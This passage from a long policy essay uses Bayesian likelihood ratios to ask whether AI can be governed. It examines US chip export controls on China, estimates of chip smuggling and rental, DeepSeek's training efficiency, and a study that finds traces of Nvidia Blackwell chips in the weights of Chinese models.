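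DeepSeek released its R1 model in the same month. If fear of Chinese competition drove the three American decisions, they are better evidence for pessimism, because pessimists expect rivalry to have this effect. We can't tell from the dates whether the cause was competition or the election. Promises that Trump's team made before R1's release would be evidence for the election, while internal memos about Chinese models would be evidence for competition. Either way, the three decisions would largely share a cause.

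The June 2026 order to Anthropic came from the same administration but went in the opposite direction. A general dislike of AI regulation does not explain it, so it should be considered separately.

### Other ways to misread events

The capacity to govern and the will to govern need separate scores. When a government drops a rule it never tried to enforce, as BIS did with the Diffusion Rule, the ratio on capacity is close to 1. The ratio on will may be higher, especially if officials say they dropped the rule because no rival would follow it.

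No outcome can refute a vague verdict, but it gives less probability to what happens than a precise verdict that proves right. Suppose a chip control could fail in its first year, between one and three years, between three and ten years, or later. Someone who says only that it will work "for a time" has to spread their probability over several of these outcomes, perhaps 0.25 on each. Someone else puts 0.7 on failure between one and three years and 0.1 on each of the others. If the control fails in that period, the result favors the precise forecast by a factor of 2.8; otherwise, it favors the vague one by a factor of 2.5. Fairfield and Charman apply this reasoning to the Chilean case, where the theory about the opposition's wealthy supporters gave no reason to expect the reform in 2005 in particular. On AI, the pessimists' "not for long" and the conditional camp's "for a limited time" could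 mean the same number of years.

Predictions without a deadline have a similar weakness, since anyone can say that the predicted collapse is still on its way. Attaching an annual rate helps. Suppose a control has a 20% chance of failing each year if pessimists are right and a 5% chance if optimists are right. One year of survival gives a ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, or 1.19, in favour of the optimists, which is very weak evidence. The ratio rises to 2.0 after four years and 5.6 after ten. With these invented rates, survival from 2022 to 2026 would still be weak evidence, however confidently anyone had predicted failure.

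Both sides can also expect a law to pass, since even pessimists know that legislators can later remove its main requirements. If passage has a probability of 0.8 under optimism and 0.7 under pessimism, the likelihood ratio is 1.14, which is weak evidence for optimism. We learn more when a regulator tells a large developer to do something expensive. Optimists should also not count a law's passage, its entry into force and its first deadline as three separate successes.

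Much of the evidence consists of statements by people with a stake in the matter. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the statement, rather than the fact it asserts, as the evidence. For Bessent's announcement about military AI, the evidence is only that a Treasury secretary reported an agreement after talks with China. He would have had reason to report one whether it was firm or little more than a polite exchange, so his announcement is much weaker evidence of a firm agreement than a signed text would be.

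A related worry is that people who write predictions after the event tend to find that their own side expected it. In a symposium that includes Bennett's review, Fairfield and Charman reject the rule that researchers must test a theory only on new data, because the probability of an event under a hypothesis does not depend on when somebody worked it out. They are right in principle, but knowing the outcome can still bias people's judgment of what their side expected. The remedy is to ask what the same verdict would have led them to say if the opposite had happened.

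### False precision

All these numbers are guesses, because nobody has a sample of governable and ungovernable worlds in which to count refusals. Writing a guess as 0.4 makes it look like a measurement. Small changes in the guesses also matter. If the probability of a refusal under optimism is 0.5 instead of 0.4, one refusal raises the probability of pessimism from 50% to 58%; if it is 0.3, to 70%. After three independent refusals, the results are 73% and 93%.

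Fairfield and Charman raise many of these objections to their own approach. They write that numbers may "disguise that ambiguity with false precision", and that giving a range instead of a single figure only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere. They warn that when evidence points in different directions, as it does for AI governance, small changes can reverse the conclusion. They also think readers may accept an argument too easily because its steps are laid out in detail.

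They reply that numbers make it easier to see where people disagree. Fairfield and Charman (2022) state in *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* that one of their aims is to help experts locate their disagreements on policy questions. Someone who rejects the 64% in the example has to reject the even starting odds, the 0.7 or the 0.4, and can say which. The same assumptions are harder to find in prose. According to Bennett, his colleague Macartan Humphreys remarked that the method exposes judgements researchers had to make anyway. A writer who says that the Paris refusal "shows" that AI cannot be governed has assumed that an optimist would hardly ever expect a refusal, and few people would defend that assumption if they saw it as a number.

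The reply justifies using numbers in an argument, but it doesn't make them accurate. A range is still useful if readers treat both ends as judgements and check whether the conclusion holds at each. If a score could reasonably be anywhere from 2 to 5, it could count as either weak or moderate, so nothing important should depend on which label it gets.

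## Whether chip export controls have held

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Officials left large gaps in the controls and took years to close some of them. Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China. Yet about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and only about 10% in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it.

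### How the controls work

BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, and the bit length is the size of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporters need a licence to send chips above a set TPP to China, and BIS refuses by default.

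The rules also bind companies outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan with ASML's machines. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. Since October 2023 the licence requirement has depended on who the customer is as well as where the chips are going, so a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China cannot avoid it by taking delivery at a foreign subsidiary.

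A second set of controls covers the machines that make chips, because China could otherwise make the chips it cannot buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it aims to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. The toolmaker ASML is Dutch and several others are Japanese, so these controls depend on allied governments. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) interprets the American equipment rules of October 2023 as an attempt to match recent Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

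### Gaps and repairs, 2022 to early 2026

The first rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on performance and one on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the H100's links to other chips, left its processing power largely intact and sold the result in China as the H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on link speed, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. BIS also added a limit on performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area, to stop Chinese firms from buying many small chips that together matched a restricted one. The change took effect thirteen months after the first rule.

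Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence to export them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that together these chips could do as many 8-bit operations a second as around 220,000 H100s.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. BIS added controls on this memory in December 2024 as part of a set of rules. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the rules as aimed at delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. By then Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had been stockpiling foreign parts. Epoch AI's study of Huawei cites a teardown of the company's best chip of 2025, which contained processors from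 TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. In January 2025 BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which set out further checks for chip factories and packaging firms.

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in the same week. It addressed chips that American firms sold lawfully to other countries but that could then reach Chinese users. Eighteen allies faced few limits, countries under arms embargoes could expect refusal, and most others received a national cap. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls the caps an admission that enforcement has practical limits. With no way to police every data centre, BIS could use them to shrink the surplus of chips that might be diverted. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and allied governments protested, and BIS dropped the rule four months later.

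The older controls on China stayed in place, but in May 2025 BIS did little more than warn about rented computing. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS now treated training a model abroad for a Chinese company as a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons uses, though it did not ban such training in general.

Policy on direct sales changed direction several times. The United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, three months after introducing them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US had to resume sales to get China to restart rare-earth shipments. Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chip sales in China, according to CEIC's *China-US chip trade amid Nvidia's Trump deal*. Beijing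 then restricted H20 imports.

In December 2025 Trump went further and approved the H200 for sale to China, with 25% of the proceeds to go to the US government. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. Sales were slow to start. Nvidia's chief executive said in March 2026 that the company was starting H200 production for Chinese customers (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026), but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) later described the shipments as stalled in "regulatory limbo".

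### The November 2026 rule

Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy, which required no smuggling. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, and National Law Review (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that served Chinese customers. In June 2025, Malaysia's government was checking a report that Chinese engineers had flown in to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres, according to Fortune (2025).

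The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 limits this business by placing a duty on whoever supplies the chips. A supplier needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or one of 21 other arms-embargoed countries. Since an H100 has a TPP of 15,832, the limit is

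12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. That is enough for a company to run models or train small ones. To train the 400-billion-weight model described earlier, 758 chips at the same sustained speed would need almost four years. The Diffusion Rule had been looser, since it would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as a unit. A supplier has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must resolve the matter before shipping, or BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a violation.

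Data centre operators that already have the chips also need a licence from BIS to begin serving Chinese companies above the limit, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. Operators that were doing so before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule is also meant to stop physical diversion. Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, unless the recipient belongs to a company headquartered in the United States, in which case the supplier sends BIS monthly reports instead. Other provisions make it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, and that Malaysia will require its data centres to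 disclose their chip imports and power use.

Two exceptions to the rule could matter. It exempts computing that customers use only to recommend products or content. It also does not cover Chinese companies that rent computing inside the United States, because chips in an American data centre have not been exported.

Lawyers doubt that BIS had the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the seller ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The agency now says some rentals have been illegal since 2023. It reads the older ban on exporting chips "for" a Chinese company as covering any data centre where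 such a company uses more than half of the computing power, and it says firms that broke the ban should report themselves. National Law Review mocks this as a prohibition nobody could see at the time, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable.

Government officials seem to have disagreed as well. WilmerHale sees a sign of this in BIS's announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. If a court struck the rule down, Chinese companies could go on renting chips, but that would be a result of American law and very little evidence about whether a government can keep track of chips.

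### How much has leaked

No one can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. Each estimate comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input to produce a range of possible totals.

The first estimate starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from lawful supply chains. Epoch discounts this total because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected cases. Epoch thinks investigators have found between 10% and 80% of the diverted computing power, with a median guess of 25% drawn partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

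The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers that reporters found by a plausible volume for each, then adds an allowance for deals that bypass such sellers. This gives a median of about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Combining the two, Epoch estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power. By the same estimates, smuggling tripled from about 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the H20 restriction gave buyers a new reason to use smugglers.

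Other estimates overlap with this one but are not independent of it. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips for 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk based its cumulative figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch used parts of it in its model of the Chinese market. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three figures are wrong in the same direction.

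Customs records are a better check because they do not depend on reporters finding sellers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It equates the $2.5 billion of servers in the largest American prosecution with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and at that price the Malaysian gap would be about 180,000. This fits the wider estimate, though trade statistics can disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

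In that prosecution, the Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting the $2.5 billion of hardware to a company that was sending it on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China.

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but reporters have only insinuated this, and Epoch's model allows for none having gone there. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, alleges that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. The 50 diverted consignments of restricted Nvidia chips in the group's shipping records add up to only $13.4 million, so the largest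 totals for diverted chips depend heavily on a few unproven cases.

Chinese companies may get more compute by renting chips than by smuggling them, but rental is even harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent worldwide. That figure is only a starting point for an upper bound on Chinese use. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of that capacity, they would have 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's median estimate of all smuggled compute.

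### What the controls have kept from China

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The figure excludes smuggled and rented chips. Epoch's other estimates imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents, of which China lawfully held about 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises China's share to between 8% and 9%, and adding the upper end of the interval raises it to about 13%. Smuggling has therefore helped individual Chinese developers a great deal, but China still has far less computing power than the United States.

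China's largest AI cluster is also much smaller than the largest in the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so the comparison in computing power is worse for it:

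880,000 / 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

The share is at most 6%, even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty. Huawei's latest chip does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's chip output for now. Huawei has relied on foreign stocks that Epoch expects to run out in 2026, and with Chinese memory alone its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes that year, it would still reach only about 11%. Manufacturing is also a constraint. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch does not expect China to produce equivalent machines before 2030. The controls on memory and equipment seem to have done more lasting damage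 than the controls on finished chips, which Nvidia could design around.

Huawei does better on some measures. It connects 384 chips into a single fast system, while Nvidia's rack connects 72. Its upcoming chip may also match Nvidia's in how quickly it moves data between memory and processor per dollar. That speed matters for running models, because the hardware often spends more time fetching weights than doing arithmetic. A country that is short of chips for training could still run models widely.

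Statements from Chinese companies conflict. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said there was "no need to worry" because clusters of its chips could match the best foreign systems. Huawei sells chips that compete with Nvidia's, so it has reason to say this whether or not it is true. Buyers' behaviour is more informative. TechCentral points out that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have spent billions hoarding Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek later said it had optimised its V4 model for Huawei chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* notes that Huawei did not specify which stage of training had used its hardware.

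Prices are the most convincing sign that chips are scarce in China. In one case on Epoch's list, chips that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million in China. In another, $180 million worth sold for $230 million. Part of the mark-up pays smugglers for their risk, but buyers wouldn't pay it if they could get the same chips at the normal price.

### How much the United States permitted

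In one quarter of 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November it told analysts that it had stopped selling them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The company gave no reason. The new rental rule had appeared the day before, and the chief executive who had argued most loudly for exports to China had left the previous week.

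At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, each equal to one H100 by the TPP measure. Together they would have about as much computing power as the whole Horinger data centre, and two-thirds as much as smugglers brought in during an average quarter of 2025, by Epoch's median estimate.

| Source of computing power | Approximate size in H100-equivalents | Position under US policy |
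|---|---|---|
| H20 imports, 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 | Permitted |
| Licensed Hopper sales, one quarter of 2026 | 80,000, at the assumed price | Permitted |
| Rental abroad | Unknown, possibly the largest | Mostly tolerated until November 2026 |
| Smuggling to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Forbidden |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Limited only through equipment, memory and foreign factories |

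Smuggling is the only clear failure of enforcement in the table, although some of Huawei's output depends on parts it should not have had. Officials approved the H20 and Hopper sales. They also knew about rental and largely left it alone while they argued over whether they had the power to act. A large part of the American computing power that reached Chinese developers therefore did so with permission or at least without objection, and counting all of it as leakage underrates what the controls can do.

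### Scoring capacity and will

On capacity, China still lacked the largest clusters after four years, although a great many chips had leaked. Suppose the probability of this outcome is 0.6 if the conditional verdict is true, 0.5 if the optimistic one is, and 0.2 if the pessimistic one is. The last figure is low because pessimists expected smuggling, rental and domestic production to fill the gap soon. The likelihood ratio is then 3 for the conditional verdict over the pessimistic one and 2.5 for the optimistic over the pessimistic. It is only 1.2 for the conditional over the optimistic, which is too small to count.

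A pessimist can reply that China might have had few chips even without the controls. Its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they have less money to spend on data centres. Beijing also turned away H20s, perhaps to protect Huawei's market. A reader persuaded by this might raise the pessimistic probability to 0.4, which cuts the ratio for the conditional verdict to 1.5, while one who gives more weight to the resale prices and Huawei's weak output might lower it to 0.1, which raises the ratio to 6. The capacity score is therefore 3 for the conditional verdict over the pessimistic one, on the border between weak and moderate evidence, with a range of 1.5 to 6. Most of the figures behind this score come from Epoch, so a mistake in its count of the world's chips would affect nearly all of them.

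The government's record is worse on willingness to maintain the controls. BIS closed the H800 gap 13 months after the first rule, the memory gap after 26 months and the rental gap after 49. It dropped the Diffusion Rule, and the administration allowed H20 exports again while China was withholding rare-earth materials. This is roughly what pessimists expect of a government under pressure from its companies and its rival. But presidents of both parties tightened the controls, and the administration that approved the H200 also restricted chip rental less than a year later, against the interests of the country's most valuable chip company.

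If this mixture has a probability of 0.5 under pessimism and 0.3 under optimism, the score for political will is about 1.7 in favor of the pessimistic verdict, with a range of 1 to 3. This is weak evidence, because the 2025 decisions share one cause, the change of administration, and so count as one piece of evidence, and because optimists never promised that states would choose well.

The next two years should provide better evidence. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so by late 2028 China would have to add about six times as much per quarter as it does now just to keep its share of new capacity. If its share holds or rises even though BIS enforces the rental rule, the pessimists will have been right about hardware. If its share falls and Chinese developers still pay well above the normal price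 for Nvidia chips, the pessimists' view of capacity will be hard to defend.

Huawei's output is a second test of the controls. Epoch forecasts that in 2028 Huawei will produce about 1% of Nvidia's computing power without foreign memory, and about 11% with smuggling on a scale nobody has yet seen. Output well above 11% would mean that the equipment and memory controls had failed too. Neither test will work if the administration grants rental licences freely or a court strikes down the rule, because China's capacity would then grow with American permission.

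## What efficient Chinese models show about control through computing power

The chip controls have left Chinese developers with far less computing power than American ones. The shortage holds them back only if good models need a lot of computing power, and early in 2025 many people decided that they don't. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model and reported a training cost of under $6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Nvidia then lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

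### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training run at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

Most of those hours went on the main stage of training, which used 2,048 chips for just under two months. DeepSeek states that the total leaves out its earlier research and experiments. The total also assumes a rental price for the chips, and is much less than DeepSeek and its parent company paid for hardware. The parent, a hedge fund called High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022 and spent about $180 million on two data centres. CSIS also cites an unconfirmed estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous sources, that the two companies had about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times DeepSeek's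 total.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its weights form many separate groups and only a few groups work on any one token. It has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them for each token, so only those 37 billion count towards the training compute. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. If V3 had used all its weights for every token, training would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the EU threshold.

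V3's training figures are consistent with DeepSeek having used H800s, though some people suspected it of hiding better chips. Performing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.664 million chip-hours means that each chip sustained about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, an ordinary speed for this kind of hardware. CSIS adds that many of V3's design techniques reduce the traffic between chips, which Nvidia had slowed to make the H800 legal to export. A developer with unrestricted H100s would have had less need for these techniques.

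V3 was also less of a leap than the stock market thought. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that, over twelve years, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Twenty-one months later, a model equally good should have needed at least

10²⁵ / 2^(21/8) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

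V3 used twice that. The comparison is rough because V3 was probably better than the original GPT-4, given that DeepSeek claims results comparable to those of later American models. Still, the comparison suggests that V3 was close to the existing trend. CSIS thinks the only surprise was that a Chinese company had done it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

A year before V3, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had worked out what such a trend does to the distribution of power among developers. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training compute:

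performance = f(investment)

The function f improves over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, with two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys a better model each year, so a company with a huge budget can use the same advances to move further ahead.

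The access effect leads to Toner's conclusion that no capability will stay confined to a few companies. The performance effect means that the largest investors will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. A government that supervises those companies can learn of a danger early and prepare defences. Pilz and colleagues conclude that such oversight helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time", which is close to the conditional verdict.

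The performance effect has limits. Once a task is nearly solved, as reading handwritten digits was in the early 2000s, extra compute gives the leaders almost no advantage and everyone else catches up. Something similar may be true of misuse. If a model is good enough to help someone build a weapon, a better model elsewhere hardly matters unless it also helps with the defence. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it always would, because some fields, such as biology, may favour the attacker.

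DeepSeek's results fit both effects. It matched the performance of older American models at low cost, and because it published its methods, American companies with many more chips could use them too. CSIS quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that companies' efficiency gains end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models".

### Whether scarcity helped DeepSeek

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may have sped up China's AI progress. Engineers who can always add more chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently. Chinese engineers had limited access to chips, so they found more efficient methods. Once China can also make its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the better algorithms.

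A week later, RAND published a commentary by Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, and Ashley Lin. They point out that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which it could buy legally until the United States banned them in October 2023. They argue that if officials had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance than H100s. With the same number of H20s, V3's main training stage would have taken about a year instead of two months. CSIS likewise attributes much of DeepSeek's success to flaws in the October 2022 rules. It still wants to keep the controls, though it expects them to "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts".

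Lin and Heim add that if a lack of compute produced better innovation, small start-ups would lead the industry. This doesn't quite answer Brookings, which claims only that scarcity leads engineers to use chips more efficiently. Lin and Heim's better argument is that efficient methods come from experiments, most of which fail, and each experiment uses chips. A company short of chips can therefore run fewer experiments, even though it has more reason to look for efficient methods.

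The best evidence comes from a long interview that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave in July 2024, before his company became a subject of debate. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he says that money has never been a problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimates that China's best developers needed about four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result. He attributes half of this gap to model design and training methods and half to poorer use of data. By that estimate, almost two years of scarcity had not made Chinese developers more efficient than American ones. But Liang also says that he studied new designs to get stronger models from limited resources, which is the mechanism Brookings describes.

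Chip scarcity probably pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency while reducing what it could achieve overall. For control, it matters more whether efficient developers stop needing the best chips. If they do, we would expect them to lose interest in Nvidia's newer products.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in published weights

Chinese AI developers remained interested in advanced Nvidia chips, according to Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published it on 12 November 2026. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that followed Hopper, which includes the H100 and H800. Exporters need a licence to send Blackwell chips to China, and nobody has reported one.

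DePue's method relies on how training begins. Software first fills the model with random-looking numbers computed from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers. The chip splits this work among many parallel workers called threads, and the number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 132 units for a Hopper chip, 148 for the Blackwell B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300.

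The number of workers determines where each random number goes. Kasanmascheff repeats DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 workers, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while with 40, the same numbers go to positions 1, 41 and 81. Someone who finds both the seed and the arrangement therefore knows how many processing units the chip had. Training later changes most of the numbers, but some survive, such as those for symbols that never occurred in the training data.

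DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement. With so many combinations, some will match by luck, and he calculates that the best lucky match would be about 8 standard deviations above chance. The strongest matches for six Chinese models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above chance.

DePue then repeated the process on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) explains that 16 of the other 24 rows were very similar and that training had partly changed the remaining 8. A Hopper H100 reproduced none of the rows. With the older V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, while the B300 failed. A rented GB200 matched all 13 rows he tested from Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

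DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. A method that is wrong 12% of the time would still get all 24 right about once in twenty attempts, so this result is not conclusive on its own. The bit-for-bit matches are much stronger evidence.

| Model | Developer | Released | Matching chips | Estimated chips for the final run | Range |
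|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |
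| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | None given | None given |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may just be a copy of it with further training, so the six models probably came from five training runs. Earlier models from all four companies match Hopper chips.

The chip numbers in the table are much less certain than the chip types. DePue divided each model's training compute by the amount one Blackwell chip would deliver in about two or three months at 35% of its maximum speed. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, which is consistent with the 2,048 that DeepSeek had disclosed. But the estimates have changed between versions of the study. The Russian article reports 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for V4-Pro, both still within the ranges above. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that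 the researchers are not confident in these figures.

### What the traces leave open

The method identifies the chip that produced the starting numbers. A developer could have produced them on one cluster and trained the model on another, although that would be odd. The weights also don't record where the chips were or who owned them, so they can't show that anyone broke the law. Tom's Hardware found no law against Chinese companies renting Blackwell chips abroad, but its article appeared days before the November 2026 rule that requires licences for large rentals.

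Some of the chips could instead have come from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. One AMD chip has 304 processing units, and DePue could imitate the Blackwell pattern by switching off all but 148 or 152 of them. He could rule out AMD for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some numbers differently. Of 377 surviving values where the two differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He considers AMD very unlikely for the other five models but cannot exclude it. AMD's chips need a licence too, so the conclusion about restricted hardware would be the same.

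Few outsiders have checked the work. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but DePue does not name them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. Two days after publication, the public files covered five sets of weights but not V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The finding on V4-Flash is strong for a single unreplicated study, and the findings on the other models are somewhat weaker.

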